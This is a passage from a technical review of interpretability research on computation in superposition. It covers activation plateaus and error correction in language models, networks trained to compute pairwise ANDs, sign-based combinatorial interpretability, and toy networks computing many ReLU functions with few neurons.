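Researchers have extended the same approach from gates to small neural networks. A large network can run many unrelated small ones in superposition if only a few of them receive a nonzero input at a time. Each neuron of a small network corresponds to a random group of neurons in the large one, and averaging over the group recovers that neuron's value. The number of small networks that fit is roughly the number of weights in the large network divided by the number in each small one. For example, a layer of 10,000 neurons has room for 1,000 networks with ten neurons per layer if they share no neurons. Sharing neurons raises the limit to about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms, because the large layer has $10^8$ weights and each small one has 100.

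The small networks have to tolerate some noise, which is harder for them than for gates because a neuron in an arbitrary network can take any value, so there is no list of correct values to round to. In the first version of the construction, too much noise built up between layers. A sequel uses a different embedding to limit the noise.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

If language models compute in superposition, they should also correct errors. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel derived two predictions from this in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). First, small changes to a real activation vector should have almost no effect on the output, so a plot of the effect against the size of the change should start with a plateau. Second, a change towards a feature direction should have a larger effect than a change of the same size in another direction.

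They tested both on the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 by changing the activations in an early layer and measuring the effect at or near the output. They found plateaus around real activations, which Hänni and colleagues call weak evidence for error correction. The evidence is weak because a network without superposition could also show both effects. Many slightly different texts should be continued in the same way, so small changes should have little effect on a well-trained model's output. Any model that reads information along certain directions will also respond more to changes along those directions.

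The evidence on directions was also flawed because, as Lee (2024) pointed out, the comparison directions involved subtracting the original activation, which also removes features that were already active. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) uses a better baseline and reports that directions from sparse autoencoders can have a larger or smaller effect than it, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many of its elements are active at once.

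According to *Characterizing stable regions* (2024), the regions where a model's output barely changes appear to be much larger than the polytopes on which a ReLU network has a constant activation pattern and is affine. A plateau can therefore include many activation patterns, as one would expect if later layers cancel the differences between them.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from sparse autoencoder directions lack the plateaus found around real activations. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model rounds each feature separately, because such rounding should produce a plateau around every ordinary combination of its features. Either the autoencoder's directions are not close enough to the model's features, or the plateaus depend on more than which features are present.

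### Pure directions and mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, test for rounding along individual features. They rotate an activation in layer 2 of Google's Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same, and measure how far the activations in the second-to-last layer move. For each direction, they find the smallest rotation that pushes the median movement over 30 short texts past a threshold. They repeat this for mixtures of two directions.

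Let $u$ and $v$ be the two components of a mixture that just crosses the threshold, each in units of what its own direction needs alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the curve

$$u^p+v^p=1.$$

If only the overall size of the change matters, $p$ is 2. If each direction has its own threshold, a mixture has to be larger than a pure change to cross a threshold, and $p$ is above 2. If $p$ were exactly 2, the response would depend on a quadratic function of the change, which in $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ independent preferred directions, too few to favour every feature in superposition.

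Some of their candidate features were contrastive directions, which are differences between mean activations on matched texts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Others came from a sparse autoencoder or from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers.

| Directions | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
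| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The fourth row is the most useful control because its directions are also differences between mean activations and lack only a shared concept. The contrastive result also held in five other models and with different layers, thresholds and measures of change, with means between 2.24 and 2.63. As the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

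The effect is consistent but small. At $p=2.3$, an equal mixture of two directions has to be only about 5% larger than a pure change to cross the threshold. If a network applied $R$ to two features separately, and the threshold were the point where the output has moved by half of its maximum, the mixture would have to be about 21% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that their candidates only approximate the model's real features, which would pull $p$ towards 2. In a toy network that removes noise from 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons, the true features gave a $p$ of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values from the language models.

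The test is limited evidence for superposition, because all 33 contrastive directions could be at right angles to each other in the activation space of any of these models, and a network with fewer features than dimensions could also round each feature separately. A high $p$ does not prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

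They also discuss two rival explanations of the plateaus. Training may simply have made the model robust around the activations that usually occur, or real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full activation space, and later layers may move nearby points back onto it. This second mechanism would correct errors without relying on features being fixed directions.

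*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to these broader readings. Finlayson and colleagues moved along circles through pairs of activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured how fast the output of later layers changed. The output changed slowly around each real activation, but between two real activations it crossed a barrier, a stretch where it changed quickly. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually lay in a single slow region with no barrier. The height of the barrier separated real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 or more (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). As artificial activations passed through further layers, their lengths began to grow at the same rate as those of real ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as gradual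 error correction.

These artificial activations have the same averages and correlations as real ones but may not contain a sensible combination of features. A network might therefore treat them as noise whether it rounds each feature separately or pulls whole activations towards familiar regions. Distinguishing between these two mechanisms requires new combinations of features that are known to be correct, which so far are available only in toy networks.

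## Networks trained to compute pairwise ANDs

In all the layers so far, a designer or a random draw set the weights. Adam Newgas, an independent researcher, instead used gradient descent to train networks to compute the AND of every pair of features. Adler and colleagues also used gradient descent, but trained their networks on formulas with a few chosen ANDs. The two kinds of network differ a lot from each other, and neither looks much like the random-subset layer.

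### Training on every pair

The main network in Newgas's *Compressed Computation* has 100 features and 1,000 ReLU neurons, about one neuron for every five of the 4,950 feature pairs. Each feature has its own input coordinate, so the inputs are not in superposition. A trained linear read-off returns one value for each ordered pair. The read-off has about ten million weights, compared with 100,000 in the neuron layer, so only neurons are scarce.

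Every training input has exactly three randomly chosen active features. That makes three pairs with both features active, 291 with one and 4,656 with neither, so a network that always returned 0 would be right about nearly every pair. Newgas therefore weighted the loss, a root-mean-square error, so that the three cases count equally in total. Each pair with both features active then counts about 1,550 times as much as a pair with neither. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

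In the trained network, each neuron's input weights took almost exactly two values, typically 0.1 and −0.25. About three quarters of the weights were positive, with no visible pattern in which features had which value. The random-subset wiring also uses two values, 1 and 0, but most of its weights are 0. The trained network has no weights close to zero, so every neuron responds to every feature and contributes to every AND.

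Newgas found the same kind of weights in networks with 20 to 10,000 neurons. The network with 10,000 had enough neurons to use a separate one for each pair, but didn't. The smallest networks can't be very accurate. Below about 100 neurons, the plain form of the read-off described next would have a larger error than a weighted sum of the two features plus a constant, which is typically wrong by 0.24.

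### How the read-off cancels interference

For any two features, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights on those features. The table gives each group's output when no other feature is active. Newgas uses a bias of 0.05 for illustration.

| Group | Weights on $f_1$, $f_2$ | Neurons out of 1,000 | Neither active | Only $f_1$ | Only $f_2$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
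| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 562 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 188 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 188 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 62 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $4(A+C-B_1-B_2)$ | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The letters in the last row stand for group averages. Group C has the fewest neurons, so each of them needs the largest read-off weight, nine times that of a neuron in group A. The trained read-off weights closely match this combination. (The paper gives the share of group C as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of positive weights. This must be a misprint for $(1-p)^2$, since the shares would otherwise add up to more than 1.)

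Group A responds linearly here, so it only cancels the linear part of the other groups' responses, as the same-sign neurons do in the Gaussian layer. The AND comes from neurons with at least one negative weight on the pair.

In training, however, other features are always active. Each shifts a neuron's pre-activation by 0.1 or −0.25, as much as the pair's own features do. The combination still works because it subtracts groups with equal errors from each other. If neither feature of the pair is active, the groups differ only in their weights on inactive features, so all four have the same expected output. If only feature 1 is active, A has the same expected output as B1, and B2 has the same as C. In both cases the expected interference cancels exactly, however many other features are active.

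In the random-subset layer, averaging only the neurons wired to both features of a pair left a mean error when one of the two features was active. Subtracting the outputs of neurons wired to only one of the features, and adding the outputs of those wired to neither, would cancel this error.

Random variation remains. For three active features and 1,000 neurons, the weights above give the following values.

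| Active features of the pair | Mean of A | Mean of B1 | Mean of B2 | Mean of C | $3.81(A+C-B_1-B_2)$ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0 | 0.11 |
| only $f_1$ | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| both | 0.263 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

The error is largest for pairs with neither feature active, because all four groups then contribute noise, including the small group C, which has large read-off weights. With a threshold of ½, the average number of false ANDs per input would still be well below one.

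Other two-input gates can be computed by combining the four groups differently. Three features divide the neurons into eight groups, which is enough to compute any Boolean function of the three. But the smallest group has only about 16 of the 1,000 neurons, so the error grows quickly with the number of inputs.

### A layer of NOR gates

The numbers have a simpler description. If three features are active and $k$ of them have a negative weight on a neuron, its pre-activation is

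$$0.05+0.1\,(3-k)-0.25\,k=0.35\,(1-k).$$

The neuron outputs 0.35 when $k = 0$ and zero otherwise. This makes it a NOR gate over the quarter of the features with negative weights, since it fires only when none of them is active. A random-subset neuron, by contrast, fires only when at least two features are active.

The exact zero at $k=1$ depends on the illustrative bias of 0.05 and the rounded weights, so the trained neurons are probably only approximate NOR gates. But the NOR description helps explain why more than half of the weights were positive, which Newgas did not know. For NOR neurons with this read-off, the error is smallest when about 65% of the weights are positive. It is 6% higher at 75% and 9% higher at 50%, so an uneven split has a small advantage.

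It also helps explain why the weights depend on sparsity. The bias and weights make a clean NOR gate for only one value of $s$. With the numbers above, the read-off for a true AND is 1.0 when three features are active, 0.68 when four are, and 0.42 when ten are. In an earlier post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas reported that the two-valued weights disappeared when the number of active features varied across training inputs. He suggested that different weights suit different levels of sparsity.

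With 100 features, networks began to learn cruder solutions when about ten features were active, especially if they had no more neurons than features. Some of these networks returned roughly $0.4(f_1+f_2)$ for every pair, which is the multiple of the sum that best fits AND when the three cases (neither, one or both features active) count equally. In others, training changed only the read-off and left the neurons' weights at their initial values.

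### When the dense solution is better

Newgas compares the random variation of the two designs as they grow. The variance of a read-off is about $s^2/d$ for the dense weights and $s/(\sqrt d\,\log^2m)$ for the random subsets, ignoring constants. The dense design is therefore better if

$$s<\frac{\sqrt d}{\log^2 m}.$$

In both designs, averaging over more neurons means more noise in each neuron. A dense neuron picks up interference from every active feature, but each AND can use all $d$ neurons instead of a small shared set. The extra factor of $s$ arises because additional active features make the four groups harder to tell apart.

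The formula is of little use for understanding the networks that Newgas trained. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, it gives a limit of 1.5 active features, below the three he used. The sparse design would require a connection probability of 0.67, which isn't sparse. For a million features and a million neurons, the limit is only about five active features.

A direct calculation at the size of the experiment, weighting the three cases equally, gives the dense weights a typical error of 0.07. Random subsets with a connection probability of $p=0.1$ have a typical error of about 0.12 if the read-off is a plain average with the best scale and constant. Using the four-group read-off and the best $p$, about 0.2, reduces this to 0.10, so the dense weights are only a little more accurate.

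Weight decay also favours dense solutions, regardless of their accuracy. A read-off that spreads a total weight of 1 over ten neurons has a penalty of 0.1, while one that spreads it over 1,000 neurons has a penalty of 0.001. Newgas thinks this is why even the very wide networks didn't give each pair its own neuron, although that would have been less noisy. The experiment didn't compare different penalty strengths, so it can't show how much of the density is due to weight decay and how much to accuracy.

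It is also unclear how much the neurons learned. When Newgas fixed their weights at random values and trained only the read-off, the loss was worse only by a constant factor, and the read-off weights followed a similar pattern. Most of the ANDs were readable before training, as the theorem on random Gaussian weights would suggest. In a reply below his post, Newgas suggested that two-valued weights do slightly better than Gaussian ones because some Gaussian weights are close to zero, while two-valued weights let every neuron contribute fully. The experiment is good evidence that training can find an accurate read-off for thousands of ANDs, but weaker evidence that training turns the neurons into gates.

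### Which neurons a feature or a pair turns on

An active feature turns off the quarter of the neurons that have a negative weight on it. Only neurons with positive weights on all the active features in a combination stay on, so each added feature reduces the number of active neurons, rather than increasing it as in the random-subset layer.

| Number of neurons, out of 1,000 | Random subsets, $p=0.1$ | Learned dense weights |
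|---|---|---|
| On with no active feature | 0 | 1,000 |
| On for a single feature | 0 | 750 |
| On for a pair | 10 | 562 |
| On for three features | 28 | 422 |
| Common to the patterns of pairs (1,2) and (1,3) | 1 | 422 |
| Common to the patterns of pairs (1,2) and (3,4) | 0.1 | 316 |

The right column again uses the rounded weights and illustrative bias. Only its value for three active features matches the training conditions, because every training input had at least three.

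The dense network fails the silence test because most of its neurons stay on when only one feature is active. It partly passes the overlap test, since pairs with a feature in common share more neurons than unrelated pairs do, but only 1.3 times as many, compared with 10 times as many for the random subsets.

The comparison of four inputs, $\Delta=a(1,1)-a(1,0)-a(0,1)+a(0,0)$, still detects a nonlinear response, but in different neurons. With no other features active, $\Delta$ is 0 in group A, −0.1 in B1 and B2, and 0.05 in C. Someone using $\Delta$ to find the neurons that take part in an AND would therefore find about 438 neurons with a negative weight on at least one of the two features and miss the 562 that respond most strongly to the pair.

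### Reading a formula from the signs of the weights

Adler and colleagues trained networks to evaluate a Boolean formula, an OR of several ANDs. One network has 16 inputs and 16 neurons, and its formula contains eight pairwise ANDs. They looked for patterns in the signs of the weights and biases instead of recording activations, and they call this method combinatorial interpretability.

They explain their findings with feature channel coding. Each AND has a feature channel, a group of neurons that both of its inputs use. Different ANDs have different groups, which may overlap. Feature channels are similar to the output channels in Adler and Shavit's construction, except that the network learns the groups during training.

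The neurons in a channel act as positive or negative witnesses for the AND of a pair of inputs. A positive witness has positive weights on both inputs and a positive output weight, so its firing is evidence that the AND is true. A negative witness has input weights of opposite signs and a negative output weight. It fires when the positively weighted input is active without the other, which is evidence against the AND. The table shows how the two work together, using illustrative round numbers.

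| Active inputs | Positive witness: $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2-\tfrac12)$ | Two negative witnesses: $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1-f_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(f_2-f_1)$ | Positive minus half the negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1½ | 0 | 1½ |

The positive witness has a bias of only −½, so it also fires when just one input is active. The negative witnesses cancel that response, so the network doesn't need a precise threshold in every neuron.

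To find which inputs belong to the same AND, Adler and colleagues take each input's column of first-layer weights, one per neuron, and correlate the columns' absolute values. Two inputs of the same AND should have large weights on the same neurons and small weights elsewhere, so their columns should correlate strongly. The correlation ignores signs because the two inputs' weights have the same sign in a positive witness and opposite signs in a negative one. The signs are used afterwards to tell which kind of witness each neuron is.

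In the network with 16 neurons, this procedure recovers the AND of inputs 3 and 11, counting from 0. The code for this AND consists of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. If the other seven codes are about as large, each neuron belongs to three codes on average. A single neuron therefore gives little information about which AND is true, but the whole group can identify it.

### When formulas get crowded

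The network in this example has two neurons for every AND, so it doesn't have to compute in superposition. Adler and colleagues tested networks with more ANDs per neuron, using ANDs of four inputs instead of two. The error began to rise once there were about as many ANDs as neurons. They acknowledge that their networks do not really achieve superposition. The codes share neurons, but the experiments don't show that this sharing lets a network compute more gates than it has neurons.

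Later experiments support the idea that overlapping codes interfere. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) split each neuron of a network into several neurons with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On Boolean tasks, using the formula to choose the splits reduced the overlap between its ANDs and raised accuracy. Random splits worked nearly as well, which suggests that reducing overlap matters more than giving each AND a particular set of neurons.

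*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) tracks such codes during training. Most of its examples have 16 or 32 neurons and 8 or 16 ANDs of four inputs each. At the start, some neurons happened to have weights close to a useful code. Training strengthened some of these near-codes. Others were lost, most often on neurons that already carried many codes. In one run, a neuron would have ended up with four positive codes, but training moved one of them to a neuron with fewer codes.

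That run also shows how much of the final code can come from the random starting weights. The fully trained network had an accuracy of 0.978. Bebchuk and Shavit selected the largest quarter of its weights, reset them to their starting values and set all other weights to zero. This network already had an accuracy of 0.856 and many more codes than the full network had before training. Training the selected weights raised the accuracy to 0.963 but produced a different arrangement of codes from the original. The formula therefore doesn't determine a unique code, and two networks can compute it equally well without having similar weights.

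### Objections to reading codes from signs

Signs alone are weak evidence of a code, because random weights produce the same patterns. Two random weights are both positive in a quarter of neurons and have opposite signs in half. With 16 neurons and random weights, about one in five pairs of inputs has two positive weights on at least six neurons. A six-neuron code is therefore convincing only if its weights are also clearly larger than the others. For ANDs of four inputs, about 31% of random sign patterns match one of the two standard codes (four positive signs, or one positive and three negative).

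Bebchuk and Shavit address this problem by adding a margin, which is a code's smallest weight after reversing the sign of weights that should be negative. A neuron with weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.02 has the right signs for a positive code, but its margin is only 0.02. They also find patterns in trained networks, such as two positive and two negative weights, that match neither standard code.

The correlation method uses magnitudes, but 16 neurons give it few data points. Sixteen inputs form 120 pairs, and only eight are in the formula. Even if the columns in each wrong pair were unrelated, about one of the 112 wrong pairs would have a correlation above 0.6 by chance. The number of wrong pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so a larger network needs either stronger correlations or more neurons to distinguish the correct pairs from the wrong ones. An input that belongs to several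 ANDs is also harder to match, because its column mixes several codes and correlates less strongly with each partner's column.

The method also depends on knowing the features. In Bebchuk and Shavit's networks, a matrix mixes the inputs before they reach the neurons, and the neurons' weights show no pattern. The codes appear only after the weight matrix is multiplied by the mixing matrix. This is easy in their experiments because the mixing matrix is known and nearly always square, so the inputs are not in superposition. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the feature directions, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and any error in them would carry over to the signs.

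Superposition also makes it harder to identify gates from the signs of weights. Researchers at Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, distinguish "real weights" from "interference weights", which connect features only because the features share dimensions. Both kinds have a sign, so in a crowded network someone reading the signs could mistake an interference weight for part of a gate. A better test would be to change the weights or outputs of a proposed channel and check whether only the corresponding AND is affected.

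Adler and colleagues make strong claims for their method. *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, a 2026 workshop version of their paper, has a more modest title, but in its abstract they still claim "complete mechanistic interpretations" of several small networks. They also say the method can "exactly quantify and explain" how a network's size relates to what it can compute. The decoded examples support the claim about small networks fairly well, but supporting the claim about size would require much larger networks that are truly short of neurons.

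### Why the two kinds of network differ

The read-off is probably the main reason for the difference. Newgas's networks have separate read-off weights for every pair, so the same neuron can count towards one AND and against another, and random signs are good enough. In a network with a single output, each neuron has just one output weight, and the sign of that weight determines whether the neuron counts as evidence for or against all the ANDs it is wired to. Its input weights therefore have to be organised around the formula, and Adler and colleagues read this organisation from the signs.

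The number of required ANDs also matters. When a network must compute every pair, each of the 100 features takes part in 99 ANDs, and no group of neurons can be reserved for any one AND. Eight ANDs over 16 inputs use each input only once on average, so both inputs of an AND can share most of their strong weights. Newgas expects a network trained on only some pairs to still use all its neurons, because this averages out more noise, but he has not tested it. Training the same network on different numbers of ANDs, with a separate read-off for each AND, would help separate the effect of that number from the effect of the output.

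Sparsity and bias also matter. Newgas's network relies on sparse inputs, with only three of 100 features active, and in his illustration a small positive bias keeps neurons on until a negative weight turns them off. Positive witnesses instead stay off until their input passes a threshold, which one active input should not exceed by much. The network with eight ANDs has enough neurons to compute every AND even when many inputs are active, so it has little need to rely on sparsity.

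Feature channels are closer to the groups of neurons in the constructions, but they are not sparse. A code of six neurons takes up 38% of a 16-neuron layer, compared with 1% for a shared set of ten in a layer of 1,000. Networks with feature channels should also fail the silence test, because a negative witness fires when only one input of its AND is active. They should do better on tests of whether removing a group of neurons damages a particular AND, whereas in Newgas's network, removing any small group would slightly weaken every AND.

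Neither result carries over directly to large models. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the sign-based framework as designed for two-layer networks. Bebchuk and Shavit compare their findings to a cancer treatment that works in mice. Newgas doubts that his two-valued weights would appear outside toy models, and he knows of no solid example of such a circuit in a language model. He also gave each input its own coordinate and each output its own readout, and neither is guaranteed for a layer inside a large model.

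The loss, as well as the task, can affect which features a network learns. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, a network with 50 neurons and 100 features learns half the features and ignores the rest when trained on squared error, but learns all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error.

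## A trained network that computes 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute value of each input, an early case of gradient descent producing a layer whose neurons are shared between features. Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. One layer of ReLU neurons reads the inputs, and each output passes through its own ReLU. With six neurons for three features, training produced the obvious circuit, which uses two neurons per feature. With 40 neurons for 100 features, the result depended on sparsity. When each feature was active 30% of the time, every neuron was used for one feature. At 10%, a few neurons were used for more than one, and at 0.1%, every neuron was used for many.

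In one network that shared only a few neurons, Elhage and colleagues found a trick for handling interference. A neuron reads two features with weights of very different size and writes to their outputs with weights of reciprocal size. For example, the neuron may compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-\tfrac12x_2)$ and write to output 1 with weight $\tfrac12$ and to output 2 with weight 2.

| Input | Neuron | Output 1 (correct value) | Output 2 (correct value) |
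|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ | 2 | 1 (1) | 4 (0) |
| $x_1=0$, $x_2=-1$ | ½ | ¼ (0) | 1 (1) |

Feature 1 causes a large error in output 2, while feature 2 causes only a small one in output 1. Another neuron, which is active when $x_1$ is positive, therefore has a large negative weight on output 2. It lowers that output's value before the ReLU from 4 to below zero, so the ReLU returns zero. With equal weights, both errors would be 1, and each would need an inhibiting neuron. When both features are active, this correction wrongly sets output 2 to zero, but that is rare with sparse features.

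### An unexpectedly low loss

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested a method that splits a network's weights into components with one job each. They needed a small network with overlapping mechanisms, so they trained one with 50 ReLU neurons to compute $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, supplied the $x_i$, so the neurons had to compute the 100 ReLU functions. Each input had a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional vector, and the network read the corresponding output along the same direction.

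The natural baseline assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has a mean squared error of $\tfrac16$ when active, so the average error over all 100 features is 0.083. The trained network reached an error of about 0.06 and spread its neurons over all 100 features, which looked like computation in superposition.

Braun and colleagues themselves suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should, but their experiments didn't settle this. They therefore called the phenomenon "compressed computation", a term that Newgas later used for his networks trained on pairwise ANDs. Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the baseline at that width, while narrower vectors gave more interference and worse results.

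### The mixing term

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to the residual connection. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, by about 0.03 for a typical pair. When the residual connection carries the inputs through these directions and back, each output picks up a little of every other input. The neurons have to correct this as well, so their actual target is

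$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\sum_j M_{ij}x_j ,$$

where $M_{ij}$ is minus the overlap between directions $i$ and $j$, and $M_{ii}=0$.

The network's advantage came from this extra task. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. Using random matrices in place of $M$ restored the advantage, which grew with the size of their entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank. To test whether the nonzero $M$ only helped training find a good solution that would then work without it, they took a network trained with $M$ and continued training it on the clean target. Its loss immediately returned to the baseline.

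A short calculation shows why a clean target leaves so little to gain. Let $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ be the neurons' input and output weights. If only feature $i$ is active, with a positive value $v$, the outputs are $v$ times column $i$ of the matrix

$$A=W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}),$$

with the ReLU applied to each weight. For a perfect network, $A$ would be the identity matrix. But $A$ passes through 50 neurons, so its rank is at most 50, and every such matrix differs from the $100\times100$ identity by at least 50 in total squared error. Giving half the features a neuron each reaches exactly 50. So if only one feature is active at a time, no other use of the 50 neurons has a lower squared error. (The absolute-value network escapes this limit because it applies a ReLU after the read-off.)

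With mixing, $A$ should be the identity plus $M$. A layer of 50 neurons must miss half of the identity, which is equally large in every direction. It can miss less of the identity plus $M$, which is larger in some directions than in others, by covering the 50 largest. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the least possible squared error per feature falls from 0.50 to about 0.28 for inputs of 1. Bhagat and colleagues found the trained weights concentrated in those 50 directions.

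This can only be part of the explanation, since it leaves out negative inputs. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights by hand by factoring $M$ into two matrices, one of which has no negative entries. These weights beat the baseline but not the trained network, and the full mechanism remains unknown. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. This weakens the conclusion less than it might, because the control with $M=0$, the retraining and the sweep over sizes all agree.

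Bhagat and colleagues also resolved the doubt about sparsity by showing that networks trained on sparse inputs learn a different solution from networks trained on dense inputs. The dense solution gives half the features a neuron each and uses a constant offset for the rest. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, so they were comparing different solutions. This made the loss look less dependent on sparsity than it was.

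### Penalising the fourth power of the error

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so the target is exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. Heimersheim also co-authored both the paper that introduced the original model and the one that criticized it. The new network has no biases, and each of its 100 input features is active 2% of the time, so an input has two active features on average.

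When trained with squared error, this network still dropped half the features, as the calculation above would suggest. Sharing neurons between features could at best have matched the error from dropping half of them on inputs with one active feature. With more active features, sharing adds further error, because a positive and a negative input partly cancel in any neuron that receives both.

Training on the mean fourth power of the error favours computing all 100 features, because dropping a feature causes a large error, and this loss penalises a few large errors far more than many small ones. To measure how evenly a network spreads its error, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046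 for every larger exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8. It varied by at most 0.003 across ten random starts.

So the number four isn't special, but the result depends on the loss. Networks are usually trained on other losses, and it is an open question which of those would favour sharing for a task like this.

### A code of five to seven neurons per feature

The input weights fall into two clearly separate groups. About 11% are large and positive, around 0.34, and the rest are small and negative, around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to 5 to 7 neurons, which form its neuron set, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. Newgas's networks in *Compressed Computation* also had two-valued weights, but none of the weights were close to zero.

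The trained read-off is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights: the cosine similarity between the two, with each matrix flattened into a vector, is 0.996. A $50\times100$ matrix has no inverse, since many different inputs give the same 50 pre-activations. Given the neurons' values, the pseudoinverse returns the shortest input vector that would produce those values as pre-activations. Because the sets overlap little, the trained read-off also resembles the simplest one, in which each output adds up the neurons in its own feature's set.

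Without rescaling, the pseudoinverse would return only about half the value of a single active feature, because it has to represent 100 features with 50 numbers. The trained network returns 0.81 of the value, which requires a scale of about 1.7. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute the remaining shortfall to a trade-off, since scaling further would bring the active output closer to its correct value but would also magnify the interference in the other 99 outputs.

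The next table compares the errors when one feature is active with value 1. The 0.19 follows from the measured output. The other values for the shared code are estimates from the reported weights, assuming a scaled pseudoinverse and sets of equal size.

| | A neuron each for half the features | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the feature's own output | 0 for 50 features, 1 for the other 50 | 0.19 |
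| Typical error in each of the other 99 outputs | 0 | 0.08 |
| Sum of squared errors, average over features | 0.5 | about 0.7 |
| Sum of fourth powers, average over features | 0.5 | about 0.01 |

So the shared code probably has a higher squared error than the baseline, which ignores half the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also plot squared error for each feature, and the shared code looks far better than the baseline in that plot. But the plot covers only inputs on which that feature is positive, so it leaves out the interference in outputs that should be zero. The network approximately computes all 100 functions, with small errors on all of them instead of complete failures on 50. This is an improvement only if large errors matter more than small ones.

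### Neurons that act as ORs

The neurons have no bias, so nothing sets a threshold above zero. If the features are present or absent, a neuron's pre-activation is

$$0.34\times(\text{active features in its group})-0.02\times(\text{other active features}).$$

One active feature from the group of about 11 is enough to turn the neuron on, and cancelling its effect would take 17 active features outside the group. The neuron's on/off state is therefore an OR over the group, although its output grows as more of the group becomes active. One active feature turns on 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, two turn on about 10, and three turn on about 15.

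The trained network's wiring resembles the random-subset layer of Hänni and colleagues, but it lacks that layer's bias of −1 and so contains almost no information about pairs. A neuron in the sets of both feature 1 and feature 2 outputs 0.34 for either feature alone and 0.68 for both, which is exactly linear. The four-input comparison $\Delta$ is 0 for that neuron and only −0.02 for a neuron in just one of the two sets, so a read-off for the AND would have to magnify a tiny signal.

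If each feature were either absent (0) or present (1), there would be nothing to compute, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(0)=0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1)=1$, and the network would only be storing 100 features in 50 neurons. The nonlinearity matters because the inputs can be negative. When a feature is −1, the neurons in its own set stay off, and its small negative weights activate each of the other 44 or so neurons at 0.02. So the network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, but each is a function of a single continuous feature, not a Boolean gate that combines several.

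### Swapping codes and rebuilding the network

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether a feature's neuron set identifies it. For every pair of features $i$ and $j$ with sets of equal size, they took the activations that feature $i$ produces in its own set and placed them on the neurons of feature $j$'s set. The network's largest output was always $j$, so the result depends on which neurons are active rather than on their exact activations. This is good causal evidence for the code, though the test is fairly easy to pass. The large weights vary by only about 18%, so the swapped activations were already similar, and the test involves one feature at a time, without interference from others.

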